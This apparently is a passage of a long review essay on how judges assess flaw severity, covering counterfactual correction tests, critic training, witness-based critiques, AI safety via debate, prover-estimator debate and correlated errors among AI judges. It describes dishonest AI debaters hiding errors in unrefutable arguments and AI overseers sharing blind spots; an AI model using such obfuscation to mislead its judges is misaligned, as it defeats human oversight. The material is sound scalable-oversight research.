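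In the logic puzzle, showing that a flaw can be fixed may be much easier than showing that it can't. Suppose the author's assignment of true and false to 100 letters makes one clause false. If another assignment makes every clause true, the author can write it down and the judge can check it clause by clause. If none does, the critic has to rule out more than 10³⁰ assignments. There are often better ways to do this than checking each one, but computer scientists know of no method that produces a short proof in every case, and most suspect that none exists.

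Without the word "acceptable", no flaw would ever be fatal, because an author could always discard the work and submit something else. The definition of a fatal gap excludes repairs that need a new idea or a weaker theorem. A company might accept a patch to a program but not a redesign. A certificate cannot establish which repairs are acceptable, so whoever commissioned the work has to decide.

An easy repair also doesn't show that a flaw was harmless. One added check fixed Heartbleed, but strangers could still read memory from servers whose owners had not installed the fix. An easy repair shows that a flaw is unimportant only if the judge is deciding about the repaired version. That is usually the case for a theorem, but often not for software that is already running.

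If the judge hears only from the critic, the claim that every repair fails comes from someone with no reason to look for one that works. The author has a reason to look, and usually knows the work best. If the author replies with a repair, the judge has something specific to check, and the critic can point out any flaw in it.

If the author cannot repair the flaw, how much the judge learns depends on the author's ability, just as a failed exploit is only as reassuring as the tester is skilled. Even a very able author's failure doesn't prove that the flaw can't be repaired. An observer could reasonably have given up on Wiles's argument a month before he completed it.

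### Correcting the flaw and comparing the results

A more general test is to correct the flaw, change nothing else, and see whether the conclusion changes. Herndon and colleagues did this with the public debt spreadsheet, and METR did it with its time horizons. If the test works, the judge only has to compare two results.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) turns this test into a definition for teams of AI agents. An agent's mistake is a "decisive error" if replacing that one action with a correct one turns the team's failure into success. This differs from a decisive flaw, which is enough by itself to reject the work. A proof with two fatal gaps has two decisive flaws, but neither is a decisive error, because filling only one gap leaves the proof invalid. If a program crashes only when two bugs occur together, both are decisive errors, although neither could crash the program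 alone.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on failed attempts at tasks such as finding a fact on the web. A model reads the record of a failed attempt and guesses which step went wrong. It then edits the instructions or the plan at that point, and the agents continue from there with everything before the edit unchanged. Because the agents behave somewhat randomly, the researchers repeated each run three times and counted a guess as validated only if at least two succeeded. They counted it as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the edit but made little or no progress.

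Across three sets of web and research tasks, Ma and colleagues tested 234 guesses. They validated 49, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123, more than half, were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the correction. In one case the correction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After they added a scrolling tool and improved how the agent handled PDFs, it solved three of the inconclusive tasks with corrections of this kind.

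The test still had some success. One diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. A judge who knew nothing about the task could have rejected that diagnosis by seeing that the corrected run still failed.

Some corrections cost far too much. Nobody could settle Fisher's dispute by assigning people at random to smoke for thirty years.

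There is also often more than one way to correct the work. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each rescue the same failed attempt. They reviewed 29 attempts in which people had labelled a single decisive step, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those 14, the agents had tried several strategies and made separate mistakes in each. GPT-5 picked the labelled step 53% of the time when the label was clear and 7% when it was uncertain. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the convention of labelling the earliest error whose correction would have rescued the attempt. This gives each failure a single label, but being earliest doesn't make an error more important than the others.

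The most misleading results come from flaws that act together. The table compares two ways of measuring how each of the three main problems in Reinhart and Rogoff's analysis affects average growth at high levels of debt.

| Problem | Change if it is the only one corrected | Change if it is the only one present |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet slip | +0.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Excluded years | +1.4 points | −0.3 points |
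| Equal weight for each country | +1.7 points | −0.3 points |

Correcting one problem at a time in the published analysis makes the weighting look nearly six times as important as the slip, but putting the problems back one at a time into the corrected analysis makes the two look equally important. Both comparisons are correct. The corrections raise the average by a total of 3.4 points when made separately, but by only 2.2 when made together, because the effect of excluding some years depends on how the analysis weights the rest.

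When several errors jointly cause a failure, *DCFA* (2026) names the one whose correction reduces the failure most. Applied to the debt study, this rule would identify the weighting but not the excluded years, which matter almost as much. Testing every combination is safer, but while it takes only eight runs for three problems, it takes more than a million for twenty.

### Rewarding critics for better revisions

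Developers can use the same test to train critics. The author revises the work after reading a critique, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is better. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CTRL, a critic of computer programs whose reward depends on whether the revised program passes its tests. Nobody has to label how severe each flaw is, and a nitpick that leaves the test results unchanged shouldn't earn the critic anything.

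But a revision can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured how much of the improvement came from those other reasons. They had the model Qwen3-8B respond to writing tasks and then revise its responses under several conditions. An automatic grader gave the first drafts an average score of 72.33.

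| What the writer received | Improvement | Improvement beyond revising with no critique |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 | – |
| A generic critique | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| A critique of a different answer | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| A critique from a much larger, untrained critic | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for how good its critiques look | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 | 1.14 |
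| A critique from a critic rewarded for the whole process | 2.78 | 1.81 |

Even for the best critic, about a third of the improvement would have happened without any critique. A critic rewarded only for better revisions therefore gets credit for improvements the writer would have made anyway. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents, and also finds larger gains from the critic's feedback than from trying again without it.

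The reward in the last row comes from another AI model that reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. A small critic trained this way did better than an untrained one with about fifteen times as many parameters. In a blind comparison on 50 tasks, people preferred the writing of models trained with the small critic's help by 35 to 7, with 7 ties.

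Kim and colleagues also found that critiques from larger models scored higher when a judge read the critiques alone, but on average they barely improved the revisions. So a critique can look specific and important to a judge who sees nothing else, even when it isn't much use.

The reward has a more serious limitation for a judge who has to accept or reject the work. Kim and colleagues note that good advice can fail because the writer can't carry it out. A critic that correctly reports an unfixable flaw will get little reward because the revision will barely improve the work, while one that reports a muddled introduction may get more. Training for better revisions could therefore teach critics to prefer the flaws that are easiest to fix, even though the flaws that should lead to rejection are often the hardest to fix. The AI judge also considers whether a critique raises something important.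 This may offset the problem, but it makes the reward depend again on somebody's opinion of severity.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem on maths questions with known answers. A critic rewarded for correct revised answers became too cautious and encouraged the author to leave answers alone, including wrong ones. Giving most of the reward for turning wrong answers into right ones made the critic too aggressive, and it talked the author out of more correct answers. In each case the critic got better at recognizing one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other.

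They first trained the critic to say correctly whether an answer was right, then began rewarding it for helpful advice as well. On a set of competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter version judged 85.2% of answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for a critic trained by CTRL's method. The author's accuracy after revision was 58.4% instead of 53.9%. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports the same pattern for critics of AI-built web pages, where training the two abilities in stages worked better than rewarding either alone.

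This is fairly good evidence that helping an author and reaching a verdict are separate skills. But Xi and colleagues could train the critic's verdicts only because they had an answer key, and there is no answer key for a proof or an experiment that nobody knows how to judge.

### Critiques that carry a witness

Another approach is to consider a critique only if it comes with something the judge can check. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this a witness. It might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. A verifier must be able to check it by reading only a short part of the answer.

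A critic can make three kinds of claim. The first is incorrectness, meaning that the answer contains a specific error. The second is ill-posedness, meaning that the question is defective, for example because two readings of it lead to different answers. The third is obscurity, meaning that the answer leaves out so much that nobody could check it with reasonable effort. The verifier upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved.

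Marro and colleagues had eight AI models write questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answer each other's. After discarding faulty questions, they had 1,819 answers. The models then critiqued the answers to their own questions and objected to 618 of them. A panel of other models unanimously upheld 566 of these objections and rejected ten. Most of the rest went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science.

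The models' scores for answering questions agreed well with their results in mathematics competitions, so the procedure measures something real. Models were also far more reliable as critics than as authors. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, judged that GPT-3.5 had answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but agreed with 95% of its verdicts as a critic. Marro and colleagues also report that the rankings hardly changed when weak models replaced people as the final judges. However, people had settled only 44 of the objections to answers, which makes this result less impressive.

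An upheld witness shows that something is wrong with the answer as written, but not that the flaw is fatal. Under the rules, an author who fixes the problem during the exchange has confirmed that the critic was right, so the author can lose the point over a gap that takes one line to fill. This is reasonable in a contest between models, but an editor deciding whether to publish a theorem would want the repair to count in the author's favour.

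Under the rules, the verifier must reject a critic's claim that is true but concerns only something very minor, such as inconsistent notation. But the witness doesn't show which flaws are minor. The verifier has to decide that, and so still needs some of the expertise that the witness was supposed to replace.

In one of the published examples, a three-part answer got the first two parts essentially right. In the third, it gave the correct formula for one measure of an operator's size but called it by the name of a different measure, and it overstated a general fact. Most of the AI judges upheld the objection and called the errors substantive. GPT-3.5 voted that the objection was wrong but gave reasons that supported it. Calling the errors substantive seems fair if every part of the answer has to be right, but they would hardly matter to a reader who needed only the first two parts.

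Marro and colleagues chose mathematics because errors there often have short witnesses, and they caution against using the method where errors lack them. In the drug study, for example, the patients' records are a witness for the age difference, but not for the claim that this difference explains the result.

### When nobody has a certificate

A judge can sometimes act without knowing how much a flaw matters. If changing one line would repair the file-access function, the judge can ask for the change without finding out whether anyone could have exploited the flaw. This works as long as repairs are few and take little work, but the curl maintainers could not have treated every reported bug as an emergency.

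The judge can also put the burden on the author, as with the obscurity claim, by rejecting any work that is too hard to check. Authors who know this will write out more steps and state more assumptions, but the judge will still reject some good work, as strict proof verifiers do.

Neither policy helps when the work is finished, the repair is expensive and someone has to decide now. A hospital that learns of a confound in the only trial of a drug may have to choose a treatment years before anyone can run another trial. Until then, it has to rely on someone's estimate of how much the confound matters.

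## Does debate between AI critics help settle what a flaw implies?

A judge who has to rely on someone's estimate of how much a flaw matters could hear two AI systems argue about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such debates in *AI safety via debate* to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. They pointed out that a flaw may also be too hard to judge, because both an objection and the reply to it can have flaws.

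In "AI safety via debate", two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debaters may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one.

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second doesn't dispute that ordinary passports are slow, but replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks, so Bali is still possible. A judge who had confirmed only the usual waiting time would have chosen Alaska.

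The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true. If it is true of disputes about severity, a debater who exaggerates a flaw or plays one down should usually lose.

### What a reply adds

A critic who calls a flaw in a proof fatal can't list every possible repair. In a debate, the author offers its best repair instead, and if the author is very capable, the judge needs to check only that one.

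Irving and colleagues made this idea precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can have unlimited computing power. The more statements the debaters make, the harder the questions the program can settle.

| Statements the judge hears | What the judge can settle | Example for a proof |
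|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | Does this line follow from the last one by a familiar rule? |
| One | Whether there is a statement that passes the judge's check | Is there a wrong step? |
| Two | Whether there is a statement to which every reply fails | Is there a wrong step that no short repair can fix? |
| A number that can grow with the length of the question | Any problem in PSPACE | Who wins if every objection can receive a reply, and every reply an objection? |

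PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in the board game Go if the number of moves is limited.

The proof uses a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to a statement of this form: there is a first choice such that, for every second choice, there is a third choice, and so on, after which a quick final check succeeds. One debater makes the odd-numbered choices and the other makes the even-numbered ones. The first debater can always make the check succeed if the statement is true, and the second can always make it fail if the statement is false. So with perfect play the right side wins, and the judge only has to do the final check.

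Counting primes shows how the dispute narrows. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The debater must also say how many are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent chooses a half with a wrong count. After about twenty rounds of halving, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

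The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who always gets the final check right, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. They worry, for example, about a debate over a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The judge might still be able to check a single logical step that contains unfamiliar words, but Irving and colleagues admit that people may not be good at this.

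One of Irving and colleagues' rules also works poorly in disputes about severity, because it lets a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. This is fair when the conclusion needs every point, as a proof needs its steps, but not when the opponent has combined several weak pieces of evidence, because the rest may still support the conclusion. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence. But the judge still has to work out how much losing one point weakens the conclusion.

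### Arguing about folder names

Suppose a company wants to use GPT-4's file-access function on a public server. The critic and a defender agree that the path "/safedir_old/keys.txt" wrongly passes the function's test. The critic argues that this flaw is reason enough not to use the function, and the defender argues that the company can use it anyway.

The critic says that strangers could download the company's keys. The defender replies that the server has no folder called "/safedir_old". The critic answers that a backup program creates "/safedir_backup" every night and deletes it in the morning. The defender says that the function runs under an account that can't open the backup folder. The judge can check this by logging in to that account during a backup and trying to open a file. If the account is denied access, strangers can't currently read the backups through this function. A judge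 working alone might never have thought to ask about backups or account permissions.

The critic can then argue that the company shouldn't rely on those permissions, because a hurried administrator may loosen them without realizing that nothing else protects the backups. Nothing on the server can confirm or refute this, because it is partly a prediction about the company's staff and partly an opinion about how many layers of protection a public server needs. The defender might reply that two people have to approve any change to the permissions, which the judge could check. But if the critic says tired colleagues approve such changes without reading them, the debaters are appealing to experience the judge doesn't have.

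The debate has still made the problem smaller. A security expert could probably answer the remaining question in a few minutes without reading the function.

### Choosing which true facts to show

Irving and colleagues ran a small test of debate without words. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to a judge, six in all. One program defended the right digit and the other a wrong one. The revealed pixels had to be accurate, but each program could choose pixels that favored its digit. The judge picked the right digit for 88.9% of images, compared with 59.4% when the same judge saw six random pixels. The comparison isn't exact. The judge in the debate had to choose between only two digits instead of ten, which made the task easier, but the researchers also counted the best result for the wrong side across all nine wrong digits, which made it harder.

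Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a line. Someone who argues that a software flaw is harmless may have the same difficulty, because the best evidence is often that something is missing, such as a way for an attacker to reach the faulty code.

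Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates in ordinary language about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, and one AI system argued for each. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. Both procedures lasted three rounds. A program showed the judge which quotations actually appeared in the story.

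| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A genuine quotation is like a confirmed flaw because the judge knows the words are in the story but may not know what they show about the answer. Both sides could use genuine quotations, so the debates were partly about what true facts imply, which makes the results encouraging for disputes about how serious a flaw is.

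But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from weighing facts better rather than hearing more of them. A debater could quote a passage that the opponent had left out, so a judge who changed their mind might just have learned something new about the story. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and explanations for every case in which a human judge was wrong. The most common cause in both debate and consultancy was mainly a matter of missing evidence. In debates, the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually because they chose quotations poorly. In consultancy, the judge failed to get important quotations out of a consultant with the wrong answer.

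The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one another model predicted the judge would like best. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If this also applies to judgments of severity, a critic that has learned to make flaws sound serious will do less harm when another AI system can answer it.

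Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This is surprising, because a judge who is unsure what a fact implies would seem to benefit most from asking questions.

### When the judge can see the whole answer

Debate's advantage over consultancy tends to shrink when the judge can read the source text, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). This suggests that some of the gain in the story experiments came from finding evidence. The paper therefore uses tasks in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

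They chose 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out a rule and producing a grid. In debates, an AI author answered the problem and defended its answer, while a critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the author defended its answer unopposed. Unlike the consultants in the story experiments, the author never had to argue for an assigned answer.

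The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves, according to a review of their written reasoning.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
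|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, which approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than in consultancy. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancy.

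The three critics that helped were all better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the other two had little or no advantage. Elasky and colleagues treat this advantage as a hypothesis for why debate helped, since five pairs are too few to establish it. The two judges that debate didn't help also checked much less once a critic was present, and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

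Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe an example of each outcome in *When does debate help a weak judge?* One problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram of points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The program being judged rejected totals below a minimum, but it set that minimum too low. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, and the program would have allowed 3. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples supplied with the problem, found no mistake and approved the program. When a critic stated the correct minimum and gave a case that fails, the judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

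In the other example, a program failed when its input was 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and then dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence. This judge failed to confirm that the flaw existed, which is supposed to be the easy stage.

On the logic puzzles, most errors came from accepting the author's approach. A judge who starts from the author's rule can check every square against it without asking whether the rule is right. When the critics made mistakes, they usually approved wrong answers rather than inventing objections, especially on the puzzles. If the critic also accepts the author's rule, the debaters have nothing to argue about, and the judge sees two systems agree on a wrong answer.

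These tasks leave almost no room for disagreement about severity. A program that gives the wrong output for one valid input is wrong, and so is a grid with one wrong square. Once a judge confirms such an error, the verdict is settled, which may explain why later replies added so little. In the three pairs that benefited, verdicts based on the critic's first statement alone matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time. Replies might matter more when a judge accepts that a flaw is real but doesn't know whether it is serious.

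The researchers came closer to that situation in pilot debates about mathematics, where the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. The models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could therefore expose a real error in the reasoning without giving the judge much reason to reject the answer. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate fails as a way of checking final answers in mathematics, and they plan to use a marking scheme that gives credit for individual steps. Whoever writes the scheme would still have to decide how much each step counts.

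### Critiques of critiques

A judge could also ask for a second opinion on each critique without holding a debate. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some participants answered a question directly. Others critiqued two of those answers by comparing their reasoning, then gave their own answer. At the next level, participants compared two of these critiques, and at the highest level they compared two critiques of critiques.

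Someone at the highest level benefits from the work of six other people, so the researchers also compared the levels at equal total effort by taking majority votes among enough people at each level.

| What participants read besides the question | English, one person | English, equal effort | Maths, one person | Maths, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 57% | 66% | 86% |
| Two answers | 58% | 63% | 83% | 88% |
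| Two critiques, and the answers | 61% | 63% | 91% | 91% |
| Two critiques of critiques, and everything before | 67% | 67% | 94% | 94% |

Much of the improvement in maths came from the extra effort, since a majority vote among seven people who saw only the question already scored 86%. The rest of the gain is worth having, but each exam had only 64 questions, so the last step in maths, from 91% to 94%, is about two questions.

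When AI models wrote the answers and critiques, people who read them always did better than people working alone. But adding critiques of the critiques didn't reliably help. In three of four tests, people did slightly worse with them than with ordinary critiques, and in the fourth they did better.

Models that judged their own critiques gained little. Given a right and a wrong answer to compare, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 42.3%. Both are small models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

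Every question in these tests had one right answer, so the study measures whether another round of criticism helps people find that answer. Nobody had to judge how serious a mistake in the reasoning was. A critique of a critique could be a good place to point out that a complaint is true but trivial, though Wen and colleagues did not test this.

### Arguments too big to refute

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent wins by choosing the half of the range with the wrong count, so it must know which half that is. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an argument into parts so that one of them must be false but nobody can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, credits it to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes, and notes that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

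In one example, a dishonest debater claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors, so neither debater can say which claim it is. The honest debater loses even though everyone knows that the argument has a decisive flaw.

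Arguments that a flaw is harmless seem especially likely to take this form. To argue that the overflow in curl could never hurt anyone, a debater might go through thousands of programs that use curl and say that each one is safe. The critic may strongly suspect that at least one is unsafe but not have time to find it. This problem can arise even when the debater is honest, because an honest argument may be just as long.

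*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, described debates in which the side with the right answer can expect to do better even with limited computing power. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could check, which for a large program would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

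Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid this. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, only has to assign each one a probability, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim, marks its probability as too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. At the last step, a person judges a small claim directly. The prover gets a larger reward if the estimator was badly wrong and the prover correctly identified the direction of the error.

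Suppose the prover offers ten claims, and both systems know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can say that each claim has a 10% chance of being false and that the conclusion is certainly false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten more claims at the next step, the estimator only needs to be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the error, even if the estimator can't find it.

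Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. Their bound on that computing grows about eightfold with each additional claim the prover makes per step, so the number of claims per step has to stay small.

### How much the conclusion depends on one claim

The protocol also makes it harder for an honest prover to win, because the estimator can express a little doubt about many true claims. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The researchers measure this with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho):

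chance of getting the conclusion wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance of getting any one claim wrong

This has to hold however the errors are distributed among the claims. The lower ρ can be, the more stable the argument. For ten true claims, the definition gives very different values depending on how the conclusion follows from them.

| What the conclusion needs | Example | If one claim turns out to be false | Lowest possible ρ |
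|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | The steps of a proof | The conclusion loses its support | 10 |
| More than half | Studies that all find a drug works | The conclusion stands | 2 |
| At least one | Ten safeguards, each sufficient alone | The conclusion stands | 1 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate that majority, which gives a ρ of 4. A critic who refutes one of forty favourable studies has found a real flaw that hardly matters, whereas refuting one of forty steps in a proof may reveal a fatal gap.

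Training also takes many more debates when arguments are unstable. If the debaters break claims down five times, the number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows roughly with the fifth power of ρ, which is 32 when ρ is 2 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

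A critic may also show that a claim is less probable without refuting it. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If a critic shows that one claim has a probability of only 0.94, the combined probability falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.94, or about 0.86. This changes the verdict only if the judge's threshold for accepting the work is between 0.86 and 0.90. A judge who accepts anything above 0.80 can agree with the critic and still accept the work.

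The calculation changes if the claims are not independent. Ten claims that each have a 0.99 probability of being true could have a joint probability as high as 0.99, if they always fail together, or as low as 0.90, if no two ever fail at once. Someone has to know the subject well enough to judge which figure is closer.

The biggest limitation for disputes about severity is that the protocol assumes everyone already knows how the smaller claims combine. In the drug study, however, the judge doesn't know whether the conclusion depends on the groups having similar ages. The debaters could treat that as another claim and argue about it, but eventually a person has to answer a question directly, and the theorem assumes the answer is correct.

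Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a theorem and advice for future experiments, but no experimental results. The July 2026 version of the paper uses a new definition of stability to correct an error in an earlier version's main theorem.

### Testing severity by itself

No judge in these experiments was given a flaw that everyone accepted and asked only how much it mattered. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might help judges notice things like a hidden confound in an experiment, but say they have not tested this.

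Researchers could test whether debate helps by using unpublished data analyses, which the AI systems could not have seen in training. They would plant one error in each analysis and run it with and without the error. Comparing the two results would show whether the error overturns the conclusion, so the answer key wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of severity. They would keep equal numbers of errors that overturn the conclusion and errors that don't.

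Every judge would receive the analysis, confirmation that the error is real, and the same file of background facts, but not the corrected result. Some would decide from this material alone. Others would also read an argument from one AI system, a single critique with a reply, or a full debate. The AI systems could cite only facts in the file, so a debate couldn't help by revealing new evidence. If judges were right 65% of the time without help, the researchers would need roughly 330 independent judgments in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement to 75%.

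If debate helped under these conditions, it would be helping judges weigh facts they already had. If it helped only when the debaters could introduce new facts, its main value would be finding evidence. Comparing full debates with single critiques would also show whether later replies become useful once the judge knows the flaw is real.

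## When should a judge trust a critic's word on severity?

Some disputes about severity depend on experience that the judge doesn't have, such as knowing how often hurried administrators loosen a server's permissions. The judge then has to trust someone else's word. Philosophers have asked when a layperson can reasonably trust doctors and expert witnesses, and many of their conclusions also apply to AI critics.

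Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can have good reasons for a belief without having evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to think that someone else does. He believed in relativity, for example, although he couldn't follow the mathematics. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

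Hardwig also discussed something close to a confirmed flaw of unknown severity. A layperson may raise a devastating objection to an expert's view, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. A reasonable layperson therefore lets the expert dismiss the objection, even if it still seems good. The main exception is when the layperson has grounds to suspect bias or bad faith. Hardwig thought such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased argument on its merits.

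This advice doesn't help much when experts disagree. Hardwig conceded that if even the best experts are divided, the layperson has to suspend judgment or choose on some non-rational basis. A judge is in much the same position when a critic calls a flaw fatal and the author calls it trivial.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001) was more hopeful. *Experts* lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical of this approach, but accepts that novices are even less likely to succeed if they try to settle the disputed question themselves.

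Novices usually can't assess an expert's arguments directly, but Goldman suggested that they can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, which is some evidence that the first knows more. He put less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too. An AI critic's fluency is almost no evidence of expertise, since language models reply quickly and confidently whether or not they are right. They can also produce some reply to any objection, so a judge learns little from getting an answer unless it contains something the judge can check.

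A score on a standard test is the closest thing an AI critic has to a credential, but the test has to measure the right skill. In Jin's study, the reviewer that found the most decisive concerns also badly overrated the severity of flaws in good papers, so a high score for finding flaws would have been a poor reason to trust its severity ratings.

### When two critics agree

A judge who doubts one critic can ask another. Goldman used Bayes' rule to show that their agreement may be worth very little.

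Suppose a critic rates 80% of fatal flaws and 20% of harmless ones as "fatal". The rating has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if 30% of flaws are fatal, it raises the probability that a given flaw is fatal to 63%. The table shows how that probability changes when a second critic with the same error rates agrees.

| How the second critic's ratings relate to the first's | Additional likelihood ratio | Probability that the flaw is fatal |
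|---|---|---|
| Its mistakes are independent | 4 | 87% |
| It repeats 90% of the first critic's correct "fatal" ratings and 70% of the wrong ones | 1.3 | 69% |
| It always gives the same rating | 1 | 63% |

Goldman compared the last case to a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. He pointed out that the same is true of a second expert who isn't a perfect copy of the first, if they are just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. With AI critics, a developer can measure how often one critic repeats another's mistakes by testing both on flaws of known severity.

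*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models often make the same mistakes. It measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Pairs matched more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were more accurate. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models tend to choose those.

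*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity that also adjusts for accuracy, and again found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The paper warns that as models' blind spots become harder to detect, people will rely more on AI oversight, while the AI overseers increasingly share those blind spots.

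Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from rating severity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is closer, because its AI judges had to place work on the levels of a marking scheme. It compared large language models with "decision models", a different kind of AI judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than their accuracy against human ratings would explain. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev, even at high effort. They also tended to rate work lower than human raters did, so a judge who consulted both kinds could have received the same overly harsh rating twice.

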